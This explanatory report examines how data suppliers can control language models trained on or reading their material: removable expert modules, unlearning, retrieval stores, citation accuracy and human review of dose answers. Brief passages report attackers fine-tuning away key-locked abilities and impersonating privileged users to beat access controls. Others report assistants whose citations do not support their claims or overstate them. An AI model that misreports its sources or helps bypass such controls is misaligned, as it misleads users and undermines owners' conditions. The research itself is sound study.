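An owner can also send only the module and not its text, which gives the text some protection. To measure that protection, Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the math collection, with ten attempts to continue each one. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90 percent similar to the original. The rate was 1.6 percent for a model trained on the math data alone and 0.7 percent for FlexOlmo with the math module included. The public model, which had not seen the collection, had a rate of 0.1 percent because some openings have only one likely continuation. FlexOlmo's rate, 70 documents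 in 10,000, may be tolerable for web pages about mathematics but not for ceremonial songs. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend training the module with differential privacy.

FlexOlmo does much less about copying. The developer has a copy of the module and can run it on any question, or keep it after the owner asks for deletion. OpenMined would leave each source on a server that its owner controls, so the owner could decide whether to allow each query. FlexOlmo's modules are badly suited to this because they take part in all 32 layers. A 200-token answer could need 6,400 exchanges with the owner's server, and at 20 milliseconds each, the user would wait more than two minutes.

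### Does deleting the module delete the source?

Shi and colleagues say that removing a module guarantees complete removal of its data. This holds in the basic design because the owner's documents changed only the module and its router vector. The removal amounts to exact unlearning without retraining. The guarantee doesn't cover copies of the same documents in the public text. In their experiments, the researchers kept the public text separate from the owners' collections.

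The best version of FlexOlmo includes an optional step that weakens the guarantee. After joining the modules, the developer adjusts all the router vectors together on public documents that resemble each owner's data. A classifier trained to recognize the owner's documents selects these public ones. If the archive then leaves, the remaining vectors still reflect that adjustment, including the public documents chosen to resemble the archive's. The trace is probably tiny, and the developer can remove it by restoring the original vectors and repeating the step without the archive. The developer can also skip the step, which lowers FlexOlmo's average score by about one point, to 51.3.

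The router vector can also reveal what a source's private data is about. In FlexOlmo, the vector starts as an average over the owner's private documents, and the owner then adjusts it during training. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) argue in *MetaMoE* that anyone who receives the vector learns roughly where the data lies in the space of possible texts, but they slightly overstate this by treating the vector as the average itself. An average of 2,000 herbal documents would mostly reveal that the archive is about herbs, though a similar disclosure might do more harm to a hospital or a law firm.

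MetaMoE averages the private documents with public ones chosen to resemble them. With N private and *m* public documents, the vector is

e = (N × private average + m × public average) / (N + m)

Jiang and colleagues argue that nobody can recover the private average without knowing N, which the owner never sends. But the herbal archive may say on its website that it holds 2,000 documents. If, for one number in the vector, the private average is 10 and 500 public documents average 5, the archive sends (2,000 × 10 + 500 × 5) / 2,500 = 9. Anyone who knows both counts and the public average can reverse the calculation and get 10. Jiang and colleagues also say that the list of chosen public documents carries no private information, which is hard to accept when the private data determine the choice.

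MetaMoE averaged 81.6 percent on three sets of commonsense questions with an 8-billion-weight model, and FlexOlmo averaged 77.5 percent. Part of MetaMoE's advantage comes from a final stage in which the developer trains all the modules together on the public documents. The modules adapt to one another during this stage, so deleting one no longer restores the model that would have existed without it.

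### When the shared layers have to change

FlexOlmo freezes the attention layers and everything else that the modules share. This works while a model is learning to predict text, but *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) found that it fails in later training on sample conversations and graded tasks. The researchers trained a module to use outside software tools, which requires new special tokens. With the shared layers frozen, the module scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no such training. It scored 46.4 when training could also change the layers that read and write tokens. When they trained a model on mathematics by rewarding correct answers, its rewards did not rise until they unfroze shared layers.

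Their method, BAR, therefore unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage. Each module then has its own version of those layers, and BAR averages the versions when it joins the modules. The combined model, with modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a single model retrained on everything.

Averaging the shared layers adds the sources' contributions together again. Suppose one shared weight starts at 1.0 and ends at 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in the four modules. The average is 1.15. If the owner of the last module leaves and the developer deletes only that module, the weight stays at 1.15, although it would have been about 1.07 without that owner. The deleted source still influences weights that every remaining module uses.

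The developer can still remove the fourth owner's contribution cleanly if it kept every owner's version of the shared layers. It averages the three remaining versions and then retrains the router, a step that used only 5 percent of the sample conversations in BAR's experiments. Because each owner trained independently from the same starting point, the result is what the developer would have built without the fourth. Deleting a module is therefore not enough when the shared layers were also trained, but removal still takes far less computation than retraining the whole model. A supplier who wants this option should have the contract require the developer to keep the separate versions, because the averaged model doesn't contain them.

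Morrison and colleagues tested replacing a module rather than removing it. When they swapped an old code module for a better one, the coding score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category's score changed by more than 2 points. This shows that a module can be replaced with little effect on other skills, but test scores can't be used to determine whether any trace of the old module remained.

A developer can also train on everything in one run and control which weights each document updates. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves some weights for data that the developer may later want to remove, and that data updates only those weights. During training on all other documents, the program sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model is trained to work without them. In the toy model, the archive would update only *a*, and the encyclopedia would update only *w*, with *a* set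 to zero. Whichever source comes first in training, *w* ends at 0.50. To remove the archive, the developer sets *a* to zero permanently.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar method to an already trained mixture-of-experts model, to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts. Removal is less exact here because hazardous and non-hazardous data both update the routers, and the original experts lose the hazardous knowledge only through gradual decay. With either method, the developer must know which documents belong to the removable set, so the documents must still have their source labels at training time.

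### From eight collections to thousands of suppliers

Most of FlexOlmo's seven owned collections group text by kind, such as news or creative writing, rather than by supplier. The news module is trained on text from many publishers. If one newspaper withdraws, the developer must either remove the whole module or retrain it without that paper, as in sharded training.

Giving every supplier a module would avoid this, but the modules are large. FlexOlmo has 37 billion weights. The public model accounts for 7 billion of them, and the other seven modules have about 4.3 billion each. With a thousand suppliers, the model would have more than 4 trillion weights. The herbal archive has about 2.7 million tokens, so a module of its own would have roughly 1,600 weights for every token.

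*FlexMoRE* (2026) proposes much smaller modules. A supplier trains a correction to the public module's table of weights instead of a whole new table. The correction is written as the product of two thin tables. A full table of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million entries, while a correction with thin tables 8 entries wide has 64,000, or 250 times fewer. Corrections can have different widths, so a large publisher could have a bigger one than a village archive. Whenever the router picks a correction, the model must also run the public module it corrects.

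This could make storage practical for thousands of suppliers, but the router would still have to choose among their modules. In FlexOlmo's basic design, each router vector is trained only to choose between its own module and the public one, and nobody trains two owners' modules against each other. To compensate, Shi and colleagues add a penalty to each owner's score, which helped a little with four collections. Forty archives of herbal medicine would have very similar vectors, and a question about willow bark might go to any of them.

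Modules can also form without labels, which are ambiguous and hard to obtain. *EMO* (2026) has the router choose a small group of experts for each document and makes every token in that document use the same group. The groups then come to specialize by subject. But documents about willow bark would probably share a group whoever supplied them, so the developer couldn't delete that group to remove one supplier's contribution without harming what the model learned from the others.

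### Permissions inside shared weights

Other researchers leave the sources blended and control who can use which knowledge. SudoLM trains a model to answer questions on restricted subjects only if the prompt contains a secret key. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker who has the weights can train such a model to behave as if it were unlocked. It cites Greenblatt and colleagues, who in 2024 recovered locked abilities with a small number of demonstrations.

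El Feghali and colleagues propose a key that rearranges about 5 percent of the weights. Their small test model recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. The key is harder to get around than a password in the prompt, but the copy problem returns once an authorized user has the key, because the supplier can't take it back.

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) describes least-privilege models, which limit how much of the network a request can use. The method rewrites each large table of weights as a sum of simple pieces, and the operator allows only the first few pieces for a given request. The capability stays in the weights, since the operator can restore every piece for the next request. Rauba and colleagues criticize output filters and steering for the same reason. The pieces also don't correspond to suppliers, so the operator can make the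 model weaker but can't switch off just what it learned from the archive.

Activation steering changes a model's internal states while it answers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *PERMIT* on hospital records with several permission levels. With written rules in the prompt, one model still disclosed restricted information in 9 percent of cases and another in 42 percent. Steering cut these rates to 0 and 2.5 percent. But the records were supplied with each question, so the experiment is better evidence about controlling text in the prompt than about controlling knowledge from training, and Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that reduced the success rate of attackers who impersonated someone with more access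 from about 90 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. Despite this large improvement, a reviewer of medical doses could hardly accept the remaining rate.

All of these methods can keep an unauthorized user from seeing an answer, which some conditions require, but none of them removes a source from the model or identifies which source an answer used. Zhang and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that knowledge is so entangled across a network that nobody can separate it without damaging the model. That is a reasonable objection to dividing up a finished model, but it applies less to FlexOlmo, which keeps the sources apart from the start. Permissioned language models, which fine-tune a separate adapter for each class of permission, are closer to FlexOlmo than to the other methods here. Zhang and colleagues object mainly to their training cost and the difficulty of updating permissions.

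### A module as a trigger for human review

To meet the archive's condition on doses, the operator can keep the archive's module off by default, turn it on for questions about herbal medicine, and hold every dose answer produced with it on until the archive's reviewer approves. An answer produced with the module off can't have used anything the model learned only in that module. Unlike a trigger based on influence scores or citations, this rule doesn't miss dose answers that draw on the module, but it holds too many, including some that would have been the same without the archive.

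The operator could reduce her workload by generating each dose answer twice, with and without the module, and sending her only those in which the dose or the warnings differ. This is a leave-one-out test that requires one extra answer instead of a training run. The operator would have to fix the random choices in generation so that they don't cause differences themselves. The archive would also have to agree that an unchanged answer doesn't count as drawing on its documents.

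The trigger becomes much weaker if the operator leaves every module on and relies on the router's choices. With four of eight modules active for every token, a router that spread its choices evenly would use each module half the time. A 200-token answer involves 6,400 choices, so the archive's module would almost certainly be active at some point in every answer, whatever the subject. The operator could set a minimum share of activity, but no experiment has yet established what that minimum should be.

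Even a high share wouldn't prove that a claim came from the archive. The archive's module started as a copy of the public one, so it may still contain information about willow bark from the public web. The router picks the archive's module because the question resembles the archive's documents, even if the answer comes from an encyclopedia. Shi and colleagues found that the public module is often active alongside the specialized ones, and that different layers use different combinations.

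In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, an expert may not correspond to a subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes an expert that an automatic labelling system associated with verbs of achievement and overcoming, such as "defeat" and "prevail". The label fitted poorly because most of the cases involved general action verbs in the same grammatical position. A record that this expert was active would be evidence about the sentence's grammar, but not about who supplied its content.

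If the combined model recommends the tea for a child while the archive's module is on, the operator knows that the archive's material could have influenced the answer. But the operator can't tell from the module whether the archive contains that recommendation, because the module doesn't store the document in readable form.

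## Keeping the source outside the model and looking it up

A developer who wants the archive's documents to stay readable can leave them out of training and put them in a searchable store. When a user asks a question, the software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model to read, which is called *retrieval*. Assistants that search the web already do this. Because the software fetches a particular document, the operator knows which supplier's conditions apply, as in NICE's 2017 template.

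Keeping the herbal archive outside the model makes its conditions much easier to enforce. The operator has a record of every passage it gave the model, so it can link to the archive and hold a dose answer if one of those passages was flagged. It can also delete all 2,000 documents the day the archive's withdrawal letter arrives. The operator can do all of this without estimating anything from the weights.

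### Index, search, insert, answer

Retrieval starts with an *index*, which the operator builds by cutting each document into passages and storing the supplier's name, credit line and conditions with each one. At 250 words per passage, the archive has about 8,000 entries.

When a user asks a question, the software *searches* the index. It can look for shared words, as BM25 does, or compare lists of numbers that an embedder computes from the question and from each passage. Access rules belong at this step because the software can drop passages before ranking them if this user may not see them or if they may not be shared in the current season. A model can't disclose a ceremonial song that it never received, in training or in the prompt. The filter depends on the operator knowing who is asking.

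The software then *inserts* the best few passages into the prompt, and the human review condition applies at this step. If the question asks about a dose and any inserted passage carries the archive's flag, the software holds the answer for the archive's reviewer. Because the rule doesn't rely on the model to report what it used, it holds every dose answer based on an inserted archive passage, along with some that didn't use the passage. To reduce the reviewer's workload, the operator can generate the answer again without the passage and compare the two, much as it could with an expert module.

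Finally, the model *answers*, marking its sentences with the numbers of the passages that support them. The software then turns those numbers into credit lines and links. Creative Commons agrees that this is easier than crediting training data, but points out that whatever the model adds from its training is still uncredited.

The archive could even keep the passages on its own server, as OpenMined would like. Retrieval needs only one or two exchanges with the owner's server per answer, while FlexOlmo's modules would need thousands. The archive could then refuse a request, count how often its passages are used, or cut off access without asking anyone. The developer would still receive the passages, and they would probably end up in its conversation logs. If the developer trained its next model on those logs, the archive's text would enter the weights, so the contract has to forbid such training.

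### SILO, a model built around the idea

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model on text with few legal restrictions and put restricted text, such as news and copyrighted books, in a datastore that the model consults only while answering. They trained the main version on about 100 billion tokens of public-domain text and permissively licensed software, most of it code and legal documents. They left out text that requires credit because nobody has settled what giving credit would mean for a trained model.

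They tried two ways of using the datastore. One was to insert a passage into the prompt, as described above. The other, called kNN-LM, works token by token. For every token in the datastore, the software saves the model's internal state just before that token. While the model is writing, the software finds the saved states closest to the current one, and the tokens that followed them become candidates for the next word. It then mixes the two sets of probabilities:

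P(next token) = λ × P(model) + (1 − λ) × P(datastore)

Suppose the model alone gives "pain" a probability of 10 percent after "willow-bark tea eases joint", and the nearest passages in the archive give it 90 percent. With λ at 0.5, the combined probability is 50 percent. The operator can see which documents supplied the neighbors, and a deleted document can't supply any. But common words like "the" have neighbors too, so someone still has to decide which tokens to give credit for.

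Min and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 19 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 19 equally likely tokens. They compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text.

| Test text | SILO alone | With passages in the prompt | With kNN-LM | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
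| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, kNN-LM closed 91 percent of the gap with Pythia, while putting passages in the prompt closed 27 percent. The conditions were favorable, since each kind of test text had its own datastore of the same kind of text. The results are also from 2023 and a model with 1.3 billion weights, and current models are far better at using text in a prompt. Commercial assistants have mostly adopted the prompt method, which works with any model.

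### What developers have built since

*Apertus* (2025) applies the first half of SILO's design, training only on text that suppliers allow, at a larger scale. Its open multilingual model was trained without material from websites that block AI crawlers, even if the text was collected before the block.

Other researchers have tried to stop a model from memorizing facts at all. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, marked the facts in the training text, copied them to a database, and left those tokens out of the loss. The model learns to write the sentence around a fact and to look up the fact itself. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, improved the lookup. Their model produces a special marker where a fact belongs, and the software uses the model's internal state at that marker as the search query.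 The software then inserts the closest stored fact, and the model continues writing.

With 360 million weights, Co-LMLM scored 21.7 percent on SimpleQA Verified, a test of hard factual questions. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 1.3 percent, and Co-LMLM with its lookups disabled scored 0.5 percent. The two models had similar general language skills. The separation isn't complete, though, because Co-LMLM without lookups still scored 17.3 on PopQA, a test about lesser-known people and things, close to the ordinary model's 18.9. Its weights still supported some right answers, either from memory or from good guesses.

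Each stored fact in Co-LMLM links to its source document, which makes it easier to credit sources and withdraw their material. Representing sources faithfully is harder because the entries are as short as possible. A lookup after "willow-bark tea eases" might return only "joint pain", while the warning about children is in a separate entry that nothing prompts the model to fetch. Storing whole passages would serve the archive better.

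Deletion from such a database works well but not perfectly. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, deleted facts 12,228 times from 13 databases used with Zhao and colleagues' type of model, removing every alias of each fact. The model then gave the deleted answer 0.11 percent of the time with lookups disabled, 0.7 percent with lookups on and the original database, and 13.6 percent with lookups on and databases that the researchers had filled with paraphrases. For example, after someone deletes the entry for the capital, the model can still find Washington in an entry for the "seat of government."

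The model answered only about 33 percent of those questions correctly before the deletion, so the 13.6 percent it answered correctly afterward is roughly two-fifths of its original accuracy. An operator who deletes the archive's entries should therefore also search the store for other entries that restate them.

### How accurately assistants report what they fetch

An answer can link to a document in the archive and still not match what it says. The largest test on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries checked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31 percent, and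 major accuracy problems affected 20 percent. Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Results had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC study. No second international round seems to have appeared.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with web search, then fetched the cited pages and used another model to check the citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39 to 77 percent of the time. A reader who opens a page on the right subject could easily assume it supports the claim.

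That test was strict. It counted uncertain cases as failures, and its software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant to source. Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 percent for Claude with search. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), an audit of 98,020 claims classed about 11 percent as insufficiently supported. The true rate depends on the task and on what counts as support, but about one citation in 17 was wrong even in the best of these results.

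Searching more made the reports less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The archive's case is relatively easy, because one or two passages will usually answer a question about a remedy. But even the error rate of around 20 percent at the lower limit would still be far too high for doses.

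For the archive, the most likely error is a lost qualification. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied this in seven more recent systems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They call a conclusion smoothed if it has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. One agent collected evidence for each conclusion, another looked for evidence that limits or contradicts it, and a judge model scored the conclusion from 1 to 5. In every system and on every set of questions, at least 22 percent of conclusions showed material smoothing. The rate for Gemini Deep Research ranged from 85 to 93 percent. GPT Luna 5.6, one of the two best systems, opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited.

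These were conclusions drawn from many documents, which is harder than reporting one. But "willow-bark tea is a traditional remedy for aching joints", with a link to the archive and no mention of children, is this kind of error. When a publisher such as NICE forbids rewording, the software can copy the recommendation straight from the store into the answer, so the model never rewrites it. This partly solves the problem in a way that training can't, though the model could still misdescribe the recommendation in the surrounding sentences.

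### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation *faithful* only if the answer causally depended on the document. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from fetched text.) If a model learned from an encyclopedia that willow bark eases joint pain, writes that from memory, and then cites the archive's passage because it agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful.

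Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They had a model answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences onto the end of a passage it hadn't cited, and asked the same question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

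The citation moved in this way for 14.0 and 14.8 percent of sentences on two Wikipedia-based question sets, 9.1 percent on a third, and 2.9 percent on web text. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. The models had only 7 billion weights, and citations may move less often in larger ones. The test also misses some unfaithful citations, because a model that answers from memory may keep citing the right passage when the researchers plant words elsewhere.

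As with citations from memory, a correct citation lets a reader check a remedy but is a weak basis for dividing money. It also satisfies the condition of faithful representation. A developer could avoid the payment problem by paying for each passage it inserts, whatever the model does with it.

### When the document and the weights disagree

The model reads the archive's passage with weights that may already contain a different version of the remedy. For example, it may have learned a children's dose from health blogs, while the retrieved passage warns never to give children the tea. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several experiments on such conflicts, and their results differ widely. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in the passage with another, and models kept their remembered answer 47 percent of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models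 fluent passages that contradicted their memory, and the models followed the passage 96 percent of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, which is encouraging for an archive of well-written documents.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that when retrieved text conflicts with what a model learned in training, it is least likely to change the model's answer on facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is a problem for a publisher like NICE, which revises its recommendations and most needs retrieval to work when it does. After a dose changes, the store holds the new one, but the weights may still hold the old one, and the model may give the old dose despite retrieving the new one. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) describes earlier findings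 that large models sometimes disregard outside evidence that contradicts what they learned.

A model can also go wrong by following the text it is given. *Three Regimes* cites a test in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2 percent of questions correctly from its own knowledge, but only 33.7 percent when the prompt contained a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found that models using retrieval got wrong an average of 6.7 percent of the scientific questions they had answered correctly from memory.

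The archive doesn't require the model to treat its documents as true, though. Some remedies in the notebooks may be dangerous. If one is, a good answer would give the notebook's remedy and add that doctors now advise against it. This meets the condition of faithful representation and protects the patient, as long as the answer makes clear which part came from the archive.

### Questions that the search misses

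The software can apply a condition attached to a passage only if it finds the passage. Someone might ask, "What did people take for sore knees before aspirin?" The document in the archive uses the words "willow bark" and "aching joints", so a keyword search could miss it. If it does, the model answers from its weights, with no credit, no flag and no entry in the log.

Feldman and colleagues' results suggest two causes of misses. Forcing Co-LMLM to search before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points, so it had often failed to search when it should have. On PopQA, most of its errors came from searches that returned the wrong entry. An operator can easily fix the first problem by making the software search the archive for every health question, but fixing the second depends on the quality of the search.

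A miss matters more if the archive is also in the training data. If the developer kept the archive out, the answer comes from other sources and the archive's conditions don't cover that answer, just as after a withdrawal. If the developer trained on the archive and also put it in the store, the model can give the archive's own dose from memory without anyone approving it, and deleting the store wouldn't remove that knowledge. Adding retrieval to a model that has already learned the source therefore gives the supplier much less control than keeping the source outside from the start. The same is true of a model trained to cite from memory, since it has to learn the documents first.

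### What the model loses without training on the source

Looking up a document helps a model only if the model can already handle that kind of text. In SILO, the largest part of the performance gap remaining after the datastore was added came from the model itself, which was trained on little ordinary prose. Replacing it with Pythia helped much more than improving how the software encoded text for the search.

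Leaving out a few suppliers has a much smaller effect. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without websites that had opted out of crawling by January 2025. The overall difference was minimal, but the gap for medical material was noticeable. If most medical publishers, rather than one small archive, withdrew their material from training, the model might be worse at understanding the passages it fetched from them.

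Huang and colleagues note that retrieval also slows answers, lengthens prompts and creates dependence on outside search services whose results can change. These drawbacks are small for 8,000 passages. A kNN-LM datastore needs much more storage, because it holds a list of numbers for every token. With 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, the archive's 2.7 million tokens would take up about 11 gigabytes before compression, and a billion tokens would take up about 4 terabytes.

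Lookup loses almost nothing for the archive's remedies. People ask about particular plants and ailments, the answers are in particular documents, and a current model can read English prose about herbs without having trained on these 2,000 examples. Lookup loses more when a source's value lies in patterns that run through all of it, as with a songwriter's style or a language. If the healers gave their interviews in a language the model barely knows, it may fetch the right passage but misread the warning. The community would then have to choose between supplying English translations for the store and letting a developer train on enough of its language for the model to read the originals.

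## Checking queries and answers, with human review where required

Lookup attaches the archive's conditions to the passages it retrieves. If the search misses a relevant passage, the model can still answer from its weights with no conditions attached. An operator can cover both kinds of answer by checking what users ask and what the model replies.

One argument for checking queries and answers is that it targets the harm the conditions are meant to prevent. The archive wants a person to approve doses because a patient might follow a wrong one, and a dose can't hurt anybody if the model never outputs it. These checks also work on an existing model, even if nobody kept records of its training data, and the operator can change a rule the day a supplier asks. Human review has to happen at this stage because nobody can approve an answer during training.

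Much of the technology for checking queries and answers exists. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models at the point of use and found that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them.

### Sony AI's nuanced opt-in

Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI applied this idea to creative work in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (April 2026). They object that consent to training is a single yes or no. A musician who agrees can't control who uses the model afterwards, for what, or for how long, and one who declines gives up any benefit. Under their alternative, *nuanced opt-in*, rights holders state their conditions in advance, software checks each request against those conditions, and the model generates something only if the request meets them all.

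The design has two AI agents and a database called the Consent Registry. One agent identifies any works or people named in the user's prompt. The other looks up their conditions in the registry and compares them with the request. If the request doesn't meet the conditions, the system tells the user and suggests a version that would. If it does, the model generates the output and the system logs the event for credit and payment. The system refuses by default, so nobody can refer to an artist or work missing from the registry. Rights holders can set an end date, revoke their consent, or ask for reports on the queries about them.

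Hutiri and colleagues divide a prompt into components so that a condition can apply to one of them. *Descriptors* give the main content, such as a song. *Transformations* change that content, for instance by putting it in an artist's style, and *qualifiers* specify details such as length, audience or purpose. A singer could then let users put her voice on their own songs but not on anyone else's, or allow this only for private use.

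The music case study follows a request for a version of "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. Her conditions, which come from a real pilot with the music companies CreateSafe and TuneCore, allow users to combine her voice with their own original material. The request fails because it combines her voice with someone else's copyrighted song. The default would also have blocked it, because the song has no registry entry.

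Hutiri and colleagues work through this example on paper but report no working system or test results, and they concede that the accuracy of such checks "has not been established". They also leave open who would run the registry and what happens when a song's many rights holders disagree. Well-known artists might gain most, because users would name them most often.

Still, the design suits Grimes's aims because she cares about requests that name her, and software can detect those. Copyright often doesn't protect a voice or a style, and a singer may object to an imitation whether the model learned her voice from her own recordings or from a fan's uploads.

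### The subject of a query and the source of an answer

A user who asks for "breathy electronic pop with layered soprano vocals" names no artist, even if the result draws heavily on Grimes's recordings. Hutiri and colleagues accept that nobody can give consent for a whole genre, and propose that the software steer such users toward naming an artist. Their trigger checks the subject of a query, so it can miss the many conditions that depend on the source of the answer.

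The herbal archive has this problem with almost every query, because a patient with sore knees is unlikely to have heard of it. Software can recognize a question about herbal doses, but it can't tell from the question or the answer whether the dose came from the archive, since "two cups a day" could come from any source. A review flag on a retrieved passage or a record that the archive's module was on could settle this, but the check would then depend on how the developer built the model, and it was supposed to work regardless of that. Without either, the operator has to apply the condition to every answer about herbal doses, including answers about plants the archive never mentions.

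The drawbacks of such a broad rule depend on what it requires the operator to do. The operator could add the archive's warning about children to every answer about willow-bark tea without harming readers whose answers came from elsewhere. But crediting the archive in all those answers would often be false, and sending them all for review would be the greatest burden.

A check for faithful representation is easier to trigger when an answer names the archive, which is common. If an answer says "according to the archive", software can spot the name and compare the statement with the documents, even if the model wrote the sentence from memory. This covers the answers that could most damage the archive's reputation, but not those that use its material without naming it.

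### The reviewer's queue

Suppose an operator handles 10 million queries a day, and 10,000 of them ask about herbal doses. Its detector has a *recall* of 95 percent, so it flags 9,500 of the dose questions and misses 500. It also has a false alarm rate of 1 percent, so it wrongly flags 99,900 of the other 9,990,000 queries. The queue therefore holds 109,400 answers, and only about 9 percent of them respond to dose questions.

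One person who spends two minutes on each answer can review 240 in an eight-hour day, so the operator would need about 456 reviewers. Even a perfect detector would leave 10,000 answers a day to review, which would take 42 people, and the archive has one reviewer.

*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes the same problem with rare events such as contaminated samples. A small rise in the false alarm rate creates a lot of manual work, while the usual summary scores still look good. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

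| Change | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Relevant share of queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| Recall rises to 99% | 9,900 | 100 | 99,900 | 9% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 9,500 | 500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 9,500 | 500 | 999 | 90% |
| Rule covers only 1,000 queries | 950 | 50 | 99,990 | 0.9% |

Narrowing the rule does little to shorten the queue. If the rule covers only doses of plants that appear in the archive, and only 1,000 queries a day ask about those, the queue shrinks by 8 percent. Nearly all the false alarms come from unrelated queries, which the detector still has to examine.

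A narrower rule helps much more if a simple check can rule out most queries before the detector runs. Suppose 100,000 queries a day name one of the archive's plants, including all 1,000 in scope. If the detector examines only these, it catches 950 and raises 990 false alarms. Eight people could review the 1,940 flagged queries, about half of which would be relevant. This estimate is optimistic, because a detector will probably make more mistakes on questions about plants than on unrelated ones. It also assumes that every in-scope query names a plant, so it omits questions such as what people took for sore knees before aspirin.

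An answer may include a dose that the user didn't ask for, so the operator should run a detector on answers as well as queries. The operator then has to finish generating each answer before showing any of it, and users who are used to seeing words appear immediately will notice the delay.

The 500 missed questions a day add up to more than 180,000 unreviewed answers a year. The operator will therefore certainly break a condition that a person must approve every dose answer, and an honest agreement would state a tolerable miss rate. The archive could check that rate from outside by sending 60 varied dose questions. If the operator holds them all for review, the miss rate is probably below 5 percent, because a detector that misses 5 percent would hold all 60 less than one time in twenty. The archive would have to use ordinary accounts so that the operator can't treat its questions differently.

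### Whether reviewers catch the errors

According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A language model's mistakes may be harder to catch, because they usually read well, while speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense.

An experiment with 20 primary care doctors is closer to the archive's situation. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked them to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65 percent of the doctors missed each error, and 35 to 45 percent sent the faulty draft unedited. One doctor caught all four. In one draft, the AI treated a child's dangerous complication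 of diabetes as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 doctors noticed. Yet 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance. The researchers suggest that seeing mostly good drafts made the doctors less alert to the bad ones.

Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Training in AI use doesn't remove it. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 percent with the correct advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.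 About 70 percent consulted the AI voluntarily, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

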